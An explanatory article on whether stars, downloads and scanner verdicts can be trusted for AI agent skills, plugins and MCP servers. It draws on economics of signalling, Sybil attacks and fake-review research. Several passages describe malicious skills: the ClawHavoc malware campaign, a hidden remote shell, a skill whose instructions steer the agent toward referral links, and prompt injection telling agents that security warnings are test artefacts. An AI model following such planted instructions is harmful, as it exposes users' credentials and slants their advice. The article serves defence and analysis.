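# Can reputation signals be trusted for the tools and plugins that AI agents load?

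## What do AI agents load, and what signals of trust come with it?

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, send messages and call online services. Agents gain new abilities by loading components that other people wrote and posted in public catalogues, much as a phone gains apps. The catalogue usually shows who published each component and how many people have starred or downloaded it. Users who don't have time to read the code often have little else to judge a component by.

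*Agent tool* means any third-party component of this sort, and a *reputation signal* is any visible trace of other people's use or opinion of it. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 distinct skills, the most common type of agent tool, from three marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub. Agents are also using tools for more consequential tasks. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available agent functions by whether they read data, analyse it or change something in the world. Stein estimated from downloads that the share of use going to functions that change something rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

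### Skills, plugins and servers

A skill is a folder with one required text file, `SKILL.md`. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created the format and released it as an open standard in December 2025. The file starts with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary prose, according to Agent Skills' *Specification*. The folder can also include scripts and reference documents. An agent loads skills in stages. At startup, it reads only the name and description of every installed skill. When a task seems to match a description, it reads the whole of `SKILL.md`, then opens other files only as needed. It can also run a bundled script without reading it first, according to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*.

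Anthropic defines a plugin for Claude Code, its coding agent, as a directory of skills, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments), MCP servers and other components that Claude Code installs and loads as one unit.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside programs. An MCP server is a program that offers functions through the protocol, such as querying a database or sending an email. (The protocol calls these functions "tools", a narrower sense than *agent tool*.) A local server runs on the user's machine and a remote one runs on somebody else's. The protocol's documentation gives an example of each: a filesystem server that the Claude Desktop application launches locally, and a server that the software company Sentry runs on its own platform. In both cases, the agent's software requests a list of the server's functions, each with a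 written description, and passes it to the language model. The server can change the list later and notify the agent's software, which then fetches the new one.

A registry is a public catalogue that people or agents use to find and install agent tools. Registries differ in what they hold. ClawHub, the registry for an assistant agent named OpenClaw, stores the skill files itself. skills.sh mostly points to GitHub repositories, and it adds an entry when somebody downloads a skill with its command-line program, so publishers never have to log in. The official catalogue described in Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* holds only descriptions and pointers to packages hosted elsewhere, such as on npm, a public repository of software packages.

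### One installation, step by step

Suppose a user wants OpenClaw to summarise YouTube videos. The user, or the agent on the user's behalf, searches ClawHub and gets a ranked list. OpenClaw tracks stars and downloads "to improve ranking and visibility", so popularity influences the choice before the user sees the counts. The user opens a listing or two, picks a skill and runs `openclaw skills install` with its name. OpenClaw then copies the skill's folder from ClawHub to where the agent looks for skills. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that the user approves only this copying.

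From then on, the skill's name and description are in the agent's context, the text the model can see as it works. When the user pastes in a link to a video, the agent matches the request to the description, reads `SKILL.md` in full and starts to follow it. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it inside its existing session, with whatever files, passwords and network access the user's account gives it.

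Attackers exploited this sequence in early 2026. The security firm Koi, which named the campaign ClawHavoc, found hundreds of skills with professional-looking documentation and a "Prerequisites" section that listed a helper program. On Windows, the helper came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners cannot look inside, and the archive contained a trojan that logs keystrokes. Mac users had to paste a command into the Terminal that downloaded Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to copy saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware was stored outside the skill folder, so the skill itself only needed to contain plausible instructions.

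### Harm by code and harm by words

A loaded agent tool can do damage because its code runs. One of the malicious skills Koi found, `better-polymarket`, appeared to be a working search program for a prediction market. About 180 lines into the code, a command fetched and ran whatever the attacker's server sent back. It ran during ordinary searches and gave the attacker an interactive command line on the victim's machine. A malicious local MCP server is similarly dangerous. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that an attacker can run any command with the privileges of the program that connects to the server. A remote server's code runs on its owner's hardware, so the risk comes from what the agent sends it and the text it returns.

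That text is the other source of harm, because an agent treats it as instructions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ClawHub skill, `money-radar`, that compared banks, brokerages and crypto exchanges. Its `SKILL.md` told the agent to download a product list from an outside website before answering any financial question, and to always use the referral links in that list. The publisher stood to earn the commissions and could change the recommendations at any time by editing the list. The scheme needed no software exploit, because the agent gave slanted advice by following the file's instructions.

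Most attackers combine malicious code with prompt injection, meaning text that manipulates the model into dropping its safeguards. Snyk (2026), another security company, found malicious code in all 76 skills its reviewers confirmed as malicious, and prompt injection in 91% of them. For example, a skill may tell the agent that security warnings are only test artefacts and then ask it to run a setup script. As Pandey and colleagues stress, a skill adds no privileges of its own, but it can direct how the agent uses the ones it already has. Those privileges are often broad. For OpenClaw, Snyk lists access to the command line, the user's files, stored credentials, outgoing email and chat, and a memory that lasts between sessions.

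### The signals, and who reads them

Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to read the files of anything else. Most people will not read the files, so they will decide from the listing. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, each ClawHub record includes the owner, published versions, changelog, counts of downloads, installs and stars, and security scan and moderation status. The official MCP Registry contains much less information, but Model Context Protocol documentation suggests that catalogues built on it could add user ratings, download counts and scan results.

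A person on the listing page sees all of these signals, but an agent searching for skills sees whatever the search command returns. Some agents do find skills themselves. Koi wrote its audit in the voice of an OpenClaw bot that had been regularly fetching new skills from ClawHub, and Holzbauer and colleagues note that agents might also find skills on Moltbook, a discussion site for bots. After installation, the signals are no longer visible. The model starts each session with a name and description for every skill, both written by the publisher, and the format doesn't require a star count or scan result. Ranking software also uses download counts, so a faked count could move a skill higher in the results shown to people who never check the count.

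### Four questions inside the word "trust"

People who ask whether they can trust an agent tool may want to know whether it does its job without causing harm, who made it, whether anyone has altered it since its release, or what it can do once loaded. A tool can be trustworthy in one of these respects and not in another. For example, a well-known company may publish a carelessly written server, and a non-malicious skill may have far more access than its job needs.

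| Signal | What it records | Where it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | Accounts that clicked a button | Is it good? Weakly, since a click proves no use |
| Downloads | Copies of the files sent out, to people or machines | Is it good? It shows some demand |
| Ratings | Opinions from people who say they used it | Is it good? Better on usefulness than on hidden harm |
| Rank | The registry's formula, which may draw on the signals above | Nothing beyond what goes into the formula |
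| Age | Time since first publication | Is it good? Faults have had time to surface |
| Publisher name | The account that posted it | Who made it? Only if nobody else can use a confusingly similar name |
| Verified badge | A check that the publisher controls an account or web domain | Who made it? |
| Scanner verdict | A program's judgement of the files on the day of the scan | Is it good? In part also: what can it do? |

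None of the eight signals helps much with alteration. Stars and downloads accumulate under a skill's name even as the files behind it change. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills in two registries whose listings pointed to GitHub repositories that a stranger could have taken over, including one with 159 stars. A skill's behaviour can also change while its own files stay the same. Pandey and colleagues found declared dependencies on outside software in 2,871 listings, and 99% of those listings left the version of at least one dependency open, so a change to somebody else's package could change the skill.

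Popularity could in principle be a sign of safety, since heavy use gives more people a chance to notice harm. Pandey and colleagues tested this on 6,309 listings from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp. On skillsmp, the share with signs of malicious intent was 5.8% in the least-starred band, 7.4% in the middle and 6.6% in the most-starred. On ClawHub, it fell as downloads rose, from 4.6% through 2.9% to 2.0%, although only the difference between the lowest and highest bands is statistically clear. Popularity was therefore some evidence of safety on ClawHub but not on skillsmp. In both marketplaces, the more popular skills also had more access to the user's system, presumably because people prefer skills that can do more. The sample left out the skills at the very top of the popularity rankings, so the study can't show whether those are safer.

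### How much malware has turned up

Koi, which sells protection against malicious skills, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious. ClawHavoc accounted for 335 of those. By 16 February 2026, the registry had grown past 10,700 skills and Koi's count had reached 824, a bit under 8%. Koi's researcher checked each of the first 341 by hand, and the firm published the skills' names, which lets others verify the list. It put the technical markers from the later finds into Clawdex, its checking service, which it distributes as a skill on ClawHub.

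Among the published names, the same stem recurs dozens of times with a random suffix, as in `wallet-tracker-0ghsk` and `wallet-tracker-0waih`. So the 12% reflects how often one group uploaded the same malicious tool, and it is a poor guide to the odds that a particular download is malicious.

Snyk, which also sells scanning, checked 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh as of 5 February 2026, counting each combination of author and skill once. It found at least one critical issue in 534 of them (13.4%) and some flaw in 1,467 (36.8%). The 13.4% is not comparable to Koi's 12%, because it counts skills that triggered an automated alert for prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download. The 36.8% also includes honest mistakes such as a password left in a file, although Snyk's headline describes all 1,467 as "malicious payloads". The firmest figure is the 76 skills that human reviewers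 confirmed as malicious, about 2% of the sample. This is a minimum, because they reviewed only hundreds of the skills. Snyk reports that its critical detectors flagged none of the top 100 skills on skills.sh, which is reassuring about popular skills but tells us little about obscure ones.

Much of the spread between estimates comes from differences between scanners. Holzbauer and colleagues ran five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, but all five flagged only 33. The researchers then took 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged and checked whether the documentation and code in the surrounding GitHub project explained the odd behaviour. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is strong evidence that scanners raise many false alarms when they read a skill in isolation. It doesn't show how much malware exists, because the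 team had to leave out ClawHub, where the known campaigns ran but skills come without a GitHub project to examine, and because a careful attacker could build an innocent-looking project around a bad skill.

Good evidence supports a figure of several hundred malicious listings on ClawHub in February 2026, but not any single percentage for agent tools in general. Registries have since become stricter. ClawHub began screening skills with its own scanner and the malware-checking service VirusTotal, yet Unit 42 still found five harmful skills available for download between February and May, two of them built on the ClawHavoc template. The most recent broad measurement is from Pandey and colleagues, several of whom work for the firm that built the scanner they used. They rated 5.4% of listings malicious or suspicious in scans from July and August 2026. About a third of the listings with any sign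 of malice were hacking tools packaged as skills, which a security professional might want and a registry might reasonably allow. Without them, the rate would be closer to 4%.

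## When can a reputation be believed?

On ClawHub, skills with more downloads were somewhat less likely to show signs of malice, but on skillsmp, skills with more stars were not. Economists and computer scientists have explained why the same kind of signal can be informative in one market and useless in another. They wrote about job applicants, auction sites and file-sharing networks, where, as in agent registries, people must decide whether to trust strangers, and online those strangers can make up new names.

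### Signals that cost more to fake

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied how employers choose among applicants whose ability they can't see. Employers can see education, and Spence assumed that able people find it easier to get. Suppose a weak worker produces 1 unit of value and a strong worker produces 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the weak worker *y* and the strong worker *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone at or above some level *y\** and 1 to everyone else. Reaching *y\** raises pay by 1, so it isn't worthwhile for the weak worker if *y\** is more than 1, but it is for the strong worker if *y\** is less than 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, even if education teaches them nothing. If education cost both the same, no threshold would separate them.

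Stars on an agent tool are a good signal in Spence's sense if they are harder for a malicious publisher to get than for an honest one. This is true when the only way to get a thousand stars is to write something a thousand people like, which is hard for an honest publisher and harder for someone whose tool is little more than a cover for malware. But that changes if an attacker can buy a thousand stars for less than the honest publisher spent earning them.

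As an invented example, suppose a registry holds 10,000 tools, 5% of them malicious. At first, 30% of the benign tools and only 3% of the malicious ones have high download counts. Then attackers buy downloads until 60% of the malicious tools have high counts.

| | Malicious tools with high counts | Benign tools with high counts | Risk if the count is high | Risk if the count is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
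| Nobody buys counts | 15 of 500 | 2,850 of 9,500 | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| Attackers buy counts | 300 of 500 | 2,850 of 9,500 | 9.5% | 2.9% |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule in odds form. Without the count, the odds that a tool is malicious are 1 to 19. A high count multiplies those odds by the share of malicious tools with high counts divided by the share of other tools with high counts. Before the buying starts, that ratio is 3% to 30%, or one tenth, so the odds fall to 1 to 190, a probability of about 0.5%. After the buying starts, the ratio is 60% to 30%, so a high count doubles the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5%.

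In the second case, a user who picks popular tools is choosing the riskier group. Attackers needed to inflate only 285 of the 10,000 listings to cause this, and no individual listing page looks any different. The count becomes useless when attackers have inflated 30% of their tools, which matches the share of benign tools with high counts. Real registries may be closer to that point than to the honest case. On ClawHub, Pandey and colleagues found a drop in apparent malice of a little over half, much weaker than the tenfold drop in the example.

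### What keeps a publisher honest

Users also want a reputation to give a good publisher a reason to stay good. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) treats reputation as a motive for behaving well rather than as evidence of skill.

In their model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each player cooperates or defects. Two cooperators score 1 each, and two defectors score 0. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the victim loses 1. After every round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the past moves made under each name.

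Suppose players punish a defector by defecting against it in the next round, and the offender must cooperate during that round to restore its reputation. Defecting gains one point now (2 instead of 1) but loses two points in the next round (−1 instead of 1). If each player has a probability α of leaving before the next round, the expected loss is 2(1 − α). Honesty is therefore at least as good as defecting when 2(1 − α) is at least 1, so α can be at most one half. If players leave more often than that, the threat of punishment is too weak to deter defection.

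Sharing records makes cooperation much easier to sustain. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides (Loiseau, 2016), compares a market with shared reputations to one where players remember only their own dealings. With shared records, players will cooperate if they value the next round at least half as much as the current one. Without them, in a population of *N* + 1 players, they must value the next round at least 1 − 1/(2*N*) times as much. For 1,000 players that is 0.9995, so almost any impatience would make them cheat.

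The same reasoning applies to someone who publishes a tool. Call the future value of the publisher's name *V*, the gain from one betrayal *G*, and the chance that users trace the harm back to the name *d*. An honest publisher keeps *V*. A publisher who betrays its users gains *G* but keeps *V* only if users don't trace the harm back, which has probability 1 − *d*. Honesty is therefore more profitable when *dV* is greater than *G*.

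For a free skill, all three quantities can be unfavourable. The name may earn its owner nothing, or at best some status and a line on a CV. A betrayal can yield every password and access key the agent can reach, on every machine where the skill is installed. *d* is small if the skill keeps doing its advertised job while it steals. The publisher of `money-radar`, the skill that slanted financial advice towards referral links, could have collected commissions for as long as users trusted the advice.

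Popularity makes this worse in one respect, because *G* grows with each new installation while the value of a free skill's name may not grow much. A higher download count reassures users, but it also means the publisher could steal more. A company such as Sentry is in a different position because it sells software under the same name as its MCP server. Its paying customers would leave if the company used the server to rob them, so *V* is large for reasons unrelated to the registry.

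Most people who publish free software don't make this calculation, and wouldn't act on it if they did. That is probably the main reason most skills are harmless. But it leaves users relying on the publisher's character, which a star count doesn't measure. The publisher's character also can't protect them once the name passes to somebody else.

Friedman and Resnick assume that players never know when they will leave, because a player who knew which round was its last would have nothing to lose by defecting in it. A maintainer who has lost interest in a skill has similarly little to lose. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Steven Tadelis in which owners can secretly sell their names when they leave, which gives them a reason to protect their reputations until then. That incentive helps users of agent tools, but a buyer may want a trusted name only to exploit that trust once.

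### Bad records and new names

Punishment works only if the offender has to keep its name. In Friedman and Resnick's game, the one-round punishment fails when players can change names for free, because a player can defect, return under a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer. This tactic, called whitewashing, can be worth money to a seller with a bad record. Friedman and Resnick cite studies of eBay in which negative comments lowered selling prices for at least some products. eBay made users' comments follow them when they changed names, but a seller could still register again with a new email address.

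In theory, a harsher rule would restore cooperation: if every player defects forever after anyone defects once, nobody dares to start. But then one typing mistake or one vandal ends cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick therefore add a small chance of mistakes or malice to the model. They prove that no equilibrium can then achieve substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that veterans treat them badly until they have built up a record. Whitewashing stops being worthwhile because a player who does it is treated as a newcomer again. The proof requires a large population, random pairing, limited lifetimes, free name changes and a rate of mistakes that doesn't approach zero.

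Honest newcomers are worse off because nobody can tell them from returning offenders. Friedman and Resnick describe an impostor who for months deceived an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Afterwards, members agreed to provide information so that a coordinator could verify their identities, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

In an agent registry, the equivalent of dues is a long period in which few people install a new publisher's tools. This deters renaming only if the publisher loses at least as much during that period as it would gain from a betrayal, which is one point in the model. For a skill that can reach people's bank logins and cryptocurrency wallets, the dues would have to be so high that few hobbyists would accept them. Waiting is also a poor form of dues because an attacker can register fifty names on the same day and wait out the period for all of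 them at once.

Friedman and Resnick discuss two ways to avoid mistreating newcomers. The first is to charge an entry fee for each name. A fee wastes nothing overall because the money only changes hands, but it shuts out people who can't afford it. A tedious registration process instead uses up everybody's time. The second is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A certifier gives each person one identifier per community and uses encryption to keep it separate from the person's real name. A banned publisher could not return, and nobody would learn who the publisher was. The certifier must be able to reliably tell one person from another.

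### One owner, many accounts

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many names at once, for example to rate its own tools, whereas a whitewasher uses names one after another. Douceur (2002) named the attack in *The Sybil Attack* and asked whether networked computers could detect it without a trusted authority to vouch for identities.

Two accounts can directly show that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For instance, a computer could give every account a puzzle that takes a lot of processing to solve and almost none to check. Douceur proved that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. He also proved that unless every account takes the test at the same moment, an attacker can pass as any number of participants by solving the puzzles one after another on the same machine.

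Letting existing accounts vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs *q* vouchers, an attacker who controls *q* accounts can admit any number of fakes. Even an attacker with minimal resources can get several identities accepted if honest participants check identities at different times. Douceur concludes that a system with no authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, all of them check all identities simultaneously, and more vouchers are required than there are faulty participants in the system. No large open network meets those conditions. More than twenty years later, *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes the vulnerability of such networks to their lack of admission control and a trusted authority.

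Douceur's result still leaves a registry with a defence, because its owner can act as the authority if it is willing to check people and handle complaints from those it turns away. According to the result, puzzles at sign-up or users vouching for each other can't replace those checks. Douceur also warns about systems that rely on somebody else's checks without noticing. One storage system identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy feature for those addresses would have removed much of its protection. Similarly, if a registry accepts accounts from another website, its identities are only as reliable as that website's sign-up process.

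### Scores that discount fake accounts

If a registry lets fake accounts in, a large class of scores cannot fully discount them, as Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*. They model a reputation system as a graph in which each account is a point and each expression of trust is an arrow from one account to another. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of arrows, not on the accounts' labels. A score is Sybil-proof, in the sense of ranking, if no account can improve its rank by creating extra accounts. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric score is Sybil-proof.

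In the proof, an attacker copies the entire graph, with a fake account for every real one and the same arrows between them. The attacker's copy of the top-ranked account has the same pattern of arrows as the original, so a symmetric score must rate the two equally. Loiseau's slides give a stronger version in which a single extra account is enough to defeat any symmetric score. The result assumes that accounts are free and that the score uses no information from outside the graph. A plain star count is a symmetric score because it gives every account one vote. PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, is also symmetric.

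The way out is to treat some accounts differently from the start, by measuring trust outwards from a chosen account or group. Loiseau describes two such methods. Max-flow treats trust as water running through pipes from the chosen account and scores the others by how much reaches them. PathRank scores them by the best single path. Under either method, an attacker's extra accounts can't get a higher score than the attacker had. PathRank protects the ranking as well. Max-flow doesn't, because an attacker that sits on part of a rival's supply can split itself in two and cut the flow. (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, class max-flow as safe in both senses, but the reason they give covers only the score.)

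EigenTrust is the best-known algorithm of this outward-spreading kind. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were handing out fake files. Each user *i* counts its good downloads from user *j* and subtracts the bad ones. Negative totals become zero, and *i* then divides its totals by their sum, so that everybody has the same amount of trust to give out. The algorithm combines these opinions, giving more weight to the opinions of trusted users, and repeats the calculation until the scores settle:

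t(next) = (1 − a) · Cᵀ · t + a · p

Here *t* is the list of everyone's scores, *C* is the table of who trusts whom, *p* is a list of users whom the network's designers trust in advance, and *a* sets how much weight those users get. A user's score is the share of time a random walker would spend at that user. The walker usually moves from one user to another whom that user trusts, but sometimes jumps back to a pre-trusted user. Without the jumps, a ring of colluders who trust only each other would trap the walker.

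Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations of small networks with about 60 honest users. When 40% of users were malicious and colluding, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Even with no attackers, 5% of downloads would have been bad because honest users make mistakes. When colluders supplied genuine files half of the time, 28% of downloads were fake despite EigenTrust. Attackers did better still when some of them behaved perfectly and used the trust they earned to vouch for the others. These groups got about 5,000 fake downloads for every 500 genuine files they supplied, compared with about 2,500 when each attacker supplied both genuine and fake files.

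The paper also lists two attacks that it did not simulate, and both are relevant to agent tools. EigenTrust sends 10% of downloads to users with no reputation, so that newcomers have a chance. An attacker with thousands of new identities can take over that 10% and crowd out the honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues propose making sign-up harder, for example by requiring users to read distorted text from an image, but computers have since learned to do this. In the other attack, a user sends out a virus once in every hundred requests and the genuine file the rest of the time. Kamvar and colleagues state that EigenTrust does not address this attack. They thought it tolerable because people mostly used these networks to trade music and other media, but one bad copy in a hundred is a serious problem for agent tools.

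Stannat and colleagues point out that Sybil-proofness in Cheng and Friedman's sense stops an attacker from getting one account to the top, but an attacker may be content with many accounts in the middle. They compare the total score of all the attacker's accounts with the score the attacker would have with a single account. Under max-flow, this ratio grows without limit as the attacker adds accounts. They also cite an attack on a personalised form of PageRank, which works much like EigenTrust, that needs only one extra account and very large ratings in both directions. ClawHavoc has already used many middling listings in agent registries, where each near-identical copy increased its chances of appearing in somebody's search.

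### What agent registries have

Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, observes that many reputation systems rely on keeping the algorithm secret, avoiding high stakes, or having outside information about who is malicious. He proposes a system with a mathematical guarantee instead. Agent registries can't rely on low stakes because of what a loaded skill can reach. Their signals will be trustworthy only to the extent that names are costly, harm is visible, publishers expect to stay for a long time, and somebody is liable when things go wrong.

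Publishers can easily get new names. skills.sh never requires them to log in, and the ClawHavoc listings suggest that attackers could get extra names on ClawHub with almost no effort or expense in early 2026.

Users often can't see the harm they would have to report. In an example from Loiseau, a good product satisfies 85% of its buyers and a bad one satisfies 45%, and a favourable rating is informative only because those two numbers differ. `better-polymarket` searched prediction markets as promised while it opened the victim's machine to the attacker, so its users would have been about as satisfied as those of a harmless search tool. Scanners can find some of what users miss, but they seldom agree with one another.

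Long track records are also rare, if only because the field is so new that few skills can have one much longer than a year. The exceptions are publishers who built their reputations elsewhere, and a registry can use that history only if it verifies that the listing is really theirs.

Liability would change the calculation most directly. If a court can impose a penalty *L* on a publisher it catches, honesty is more profitable when *d*(*V* + *L*) is greater than *G*, and even a publisher whose name is worth nothing has something to lose. But the victim must be able to find the person responsible. The owner shown on a ClawHub record is only an account name, and a criminal who rents malware by the month is unlikely to have opened the account under a real name.

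## What has research on fake reviews and bought ratings found?

Economists have measured how much a good reputation is worth to an online seller and studied how sellers fake one. Nearly all of this work concerns shops, hotels and restaurants, where researchers can see prices, sales and complaints.

### What a good name earns

Whether honesty is profitable depends partly on how much a seller's reputation is worth. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured this with a controlled experiment. Comparing different sellers can't isolate the effect of reputation, because a seller with a long record may also write better listings, answer emails faster and stock better goods. So John Swanson, a vintage postcard dealer and co-author, sold similar goods under his own eBay name, which had a score above 2,000 and one negative comment, and under seven new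 names with no record.

Swanson prepared 200 pairs of matching lots, then used a random device to choose which lot of each pair to sell under his own name and sold the other under a new name. He kept the descriptions, postage and service the same, and listed the two lots in different weeks so that buyers wouldn't notice the match. In the 198 usable pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1% to 19%, so the result supports a modest premium but doesn't prove one. Some of the premium may also come from buyers' personal experience with Swanson rather than his public score, since past customers placed 24% of the bids under his own name and 11% of those under the new names.

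In a second experiment, the team bought postcards from three of the new names and left one or two negative comments on each. The names with complaints sold 14 of 35 lots and the clean ones sold 16 of 35, a difference that could easily be chance. Such complaints did help predict bad sales, though. Among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive comments, 0.71% of sales went badly if the seller's record was clean, and 2.5% if it had one earlier blemish. Resnick and colleagues suspect that buyers looked only at the total score on the listing and didn't click through to the comments. Other researchers found that the percentage of negative comments began to affect eBay prices only after eBay displayed it in 2003.

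### Who cheats

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, estimated review fraud without deciding whether any particular review was fake. In 2011, anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked the hotel through its site in the previous six months. Faking a review was therefore much cheaper on TripAdvisor. The team compared reviews of 2,931 US hotels on both sites to see which kinds of hotel had unusually good or bad reviews on TripAdvisor.

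Independent hotels with small owners had about seven more fake positive reviews than chain hotels with large owners. A hotel next door to a small owner's independent hotel had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. These differences are large, since the hotels averaged 37 five-star reviews and 30 one-star or two-star reviews. The estimates assume that users of the two sites don't differ in how much they like independent hotels, although the researchers controlled for many hotel features, such as age, class and location.

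Mayzlin and colleagues explain the pattern by what each owner stands to lose. An owner who posts a fake review to help one hotel hurts all of their hotels if caught. When an executive of one Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the group.

*Fake It till you make it* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) found a similar pattern among restaurants by studying the reviews that Yelp, a review site, had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total. Restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains cheated less. Restaurants facing more competition received more suspicious negative reviews. A filter can miss fake reviews and flag real ones, so the 16% is only a rough guide to fraud, but businesses that Yelp caught in a sting operation showed similar patterns.

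### How sellers buy reviews on Amazon

These studies inferred fraud from indirect evidence, but He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) observed it directly in *The Market for Fake Reviews*. Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020, they counted about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members, though some people belonged to several. Research assistants joined the groups and identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were asking for reviews.

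A seller shows a reviewer a picture of the product and a few search words. The reviewer finds the product on Amazon, buys it at full price, waits about ten days, and posts a long five-star review with photographs. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the reviewer bought the product, Amazon labels the review "Verified Purchase".

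He and colleagues calculated how many extra sales would pay for one fake review. In their example, two products each sell for $25, but the better one costs $20 to make and the worse one $15. They assume average US sales tax, a 2.9% PayPal fee and an 8% Amazon commission.

| | Better product | Worse product |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making it | $20 | $15 |
| Cost of one fake review, with taxes and fees | $24.40 | $19.40 |
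| Profit on each real sale | $3 | $8 |
| Real sales needed to pay for the review | 8.1 | 2.4 |

In Spence's model, a signal works when it is easier for good applicants to acquire than for bad ones. But sellers of worse products have more reason to buy reviews, because their products are cheaper to give away and earn more on every sale.

When the researchers first saw a Facebook post for each of these products, the average rating was 4.4 stars and the median product had 45 reviews, although earlier campaigns may have inflated both. Avoiding new, unknown or low-rated products would not have ruled out most of them.

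### What the reviews do, and what happens afterwards

The number of new reviews per week nearly doubled after sellers began recruiting reviewers. The average weekly rating rose by about a tenth of a star but returned to its earlier level within two to four weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, including the reviewers' own purchases. Many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so these increases alone don't establish the effect of the reviews.

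Amazon accidentally provided a better test in mid-March 2020, when it deleted an unusually large number of reviews. Sellers who happened to start recruiting reviewers around then paid for reviews and got almost no benefit. He et al. used 74 of their products as a comparison group for similar products whose sellers started recruiting at other times. The sales rank of the 74 products worsened by about 22%, while that of the others improved by about 16%. Sellers tended to start buying reviews when sales were already falling, which probably explains the 22% decline.

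*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, reports that when sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, average ratings fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 in eight weeks. The share of one-star reviews rose sharply, most of all for products that had been on sale for less than 60 days, where it passed 20%. Some of those reviewers may have been punishing an inflated rating rather than a terrible product, but they had still expected something better. Some economists have argued, by contrast, that fake reviews can be a harmless form of advertising. In a model by Chrysanthos Dellarocas, high-quality sellers can gain the most from fake reviews, so the faked ratings still point shoppers towards better products.

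*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* describes an experiment in which 10,000 people in the UK chose among five equally priced products on an imitation of Amazon. One product was worse than the rest and one was better. Fake reviews of the worst product made people more likely to choose it, causing an estimated loss of about 12 cents for each dollar spent. Teaching people about fake reviews beforehand reduced the loss by 44%.

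Fake reviews can also hurt people who don't fall for them, by making them distrust honest ratings. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, modelled both deception and mistrust on Amazon. In their simulations, fake reviews left shoppers worse off, moved sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and eventually harmed Amazon as well. Most of the loss to shoppers came from being misled. Mistrust did less damage because sellers who could no longer rely on their ratings competed harder on price.

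### Reviews written by language models

Sellers can now use language models to write fake reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 fake ones, telling it to vary the length, use slang and make spelling mistakes. Then 288 people in the UK judged whether each of the 50 reviews was real or fake. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and recognised only 36% of the fakes. Their average confidence was 67%, and more confident people were no more accurate.

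Seven language models did no better, with accuracies between 36% and 50%. They caught only about 9% of the fakes, and one model, Grok-3, classified every review as real. People tended to distrust glowing reviews, so they missed fake negative ones more often. The models were more likely to classify long reviews as real. These errors are relevant to AI agents that read reviews while shopping for somebody. However, the models date from early 2025, and far stronger ones now exist for both writing and detecting fakes. The test was also small and used only the text of the reviews. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained to recognise fakes did well, and other work in which detectors failed on text from an unfamiliar model.

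### How platforms look for fraud, and how sellers adapt

Even before language models, a review's text was a weak clue to whether it was fake. In one study that Mayzlin and colleagues discuss, researchers paid people to write fake hotel reviews and found that these writers described the hotels' layout less precisely than real guests did. But the writers had never visited the hotels, and a hotel's own employee would know the layout.

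Requiring a purchase makes reviews more expensive to fake, as the difference between Expedia and TripAdvisor suggests, but paid reviewers on Amazon met that requirement by buying the products. Among the products He and colleagues tracked, 98% of the reviews that Amazon later deleted came from verified purchases, compared with 96% of those it kept. The deleted reviews were also longer and had more photographs, so a shopper looking for detailed reviews would have favoured the fakes.

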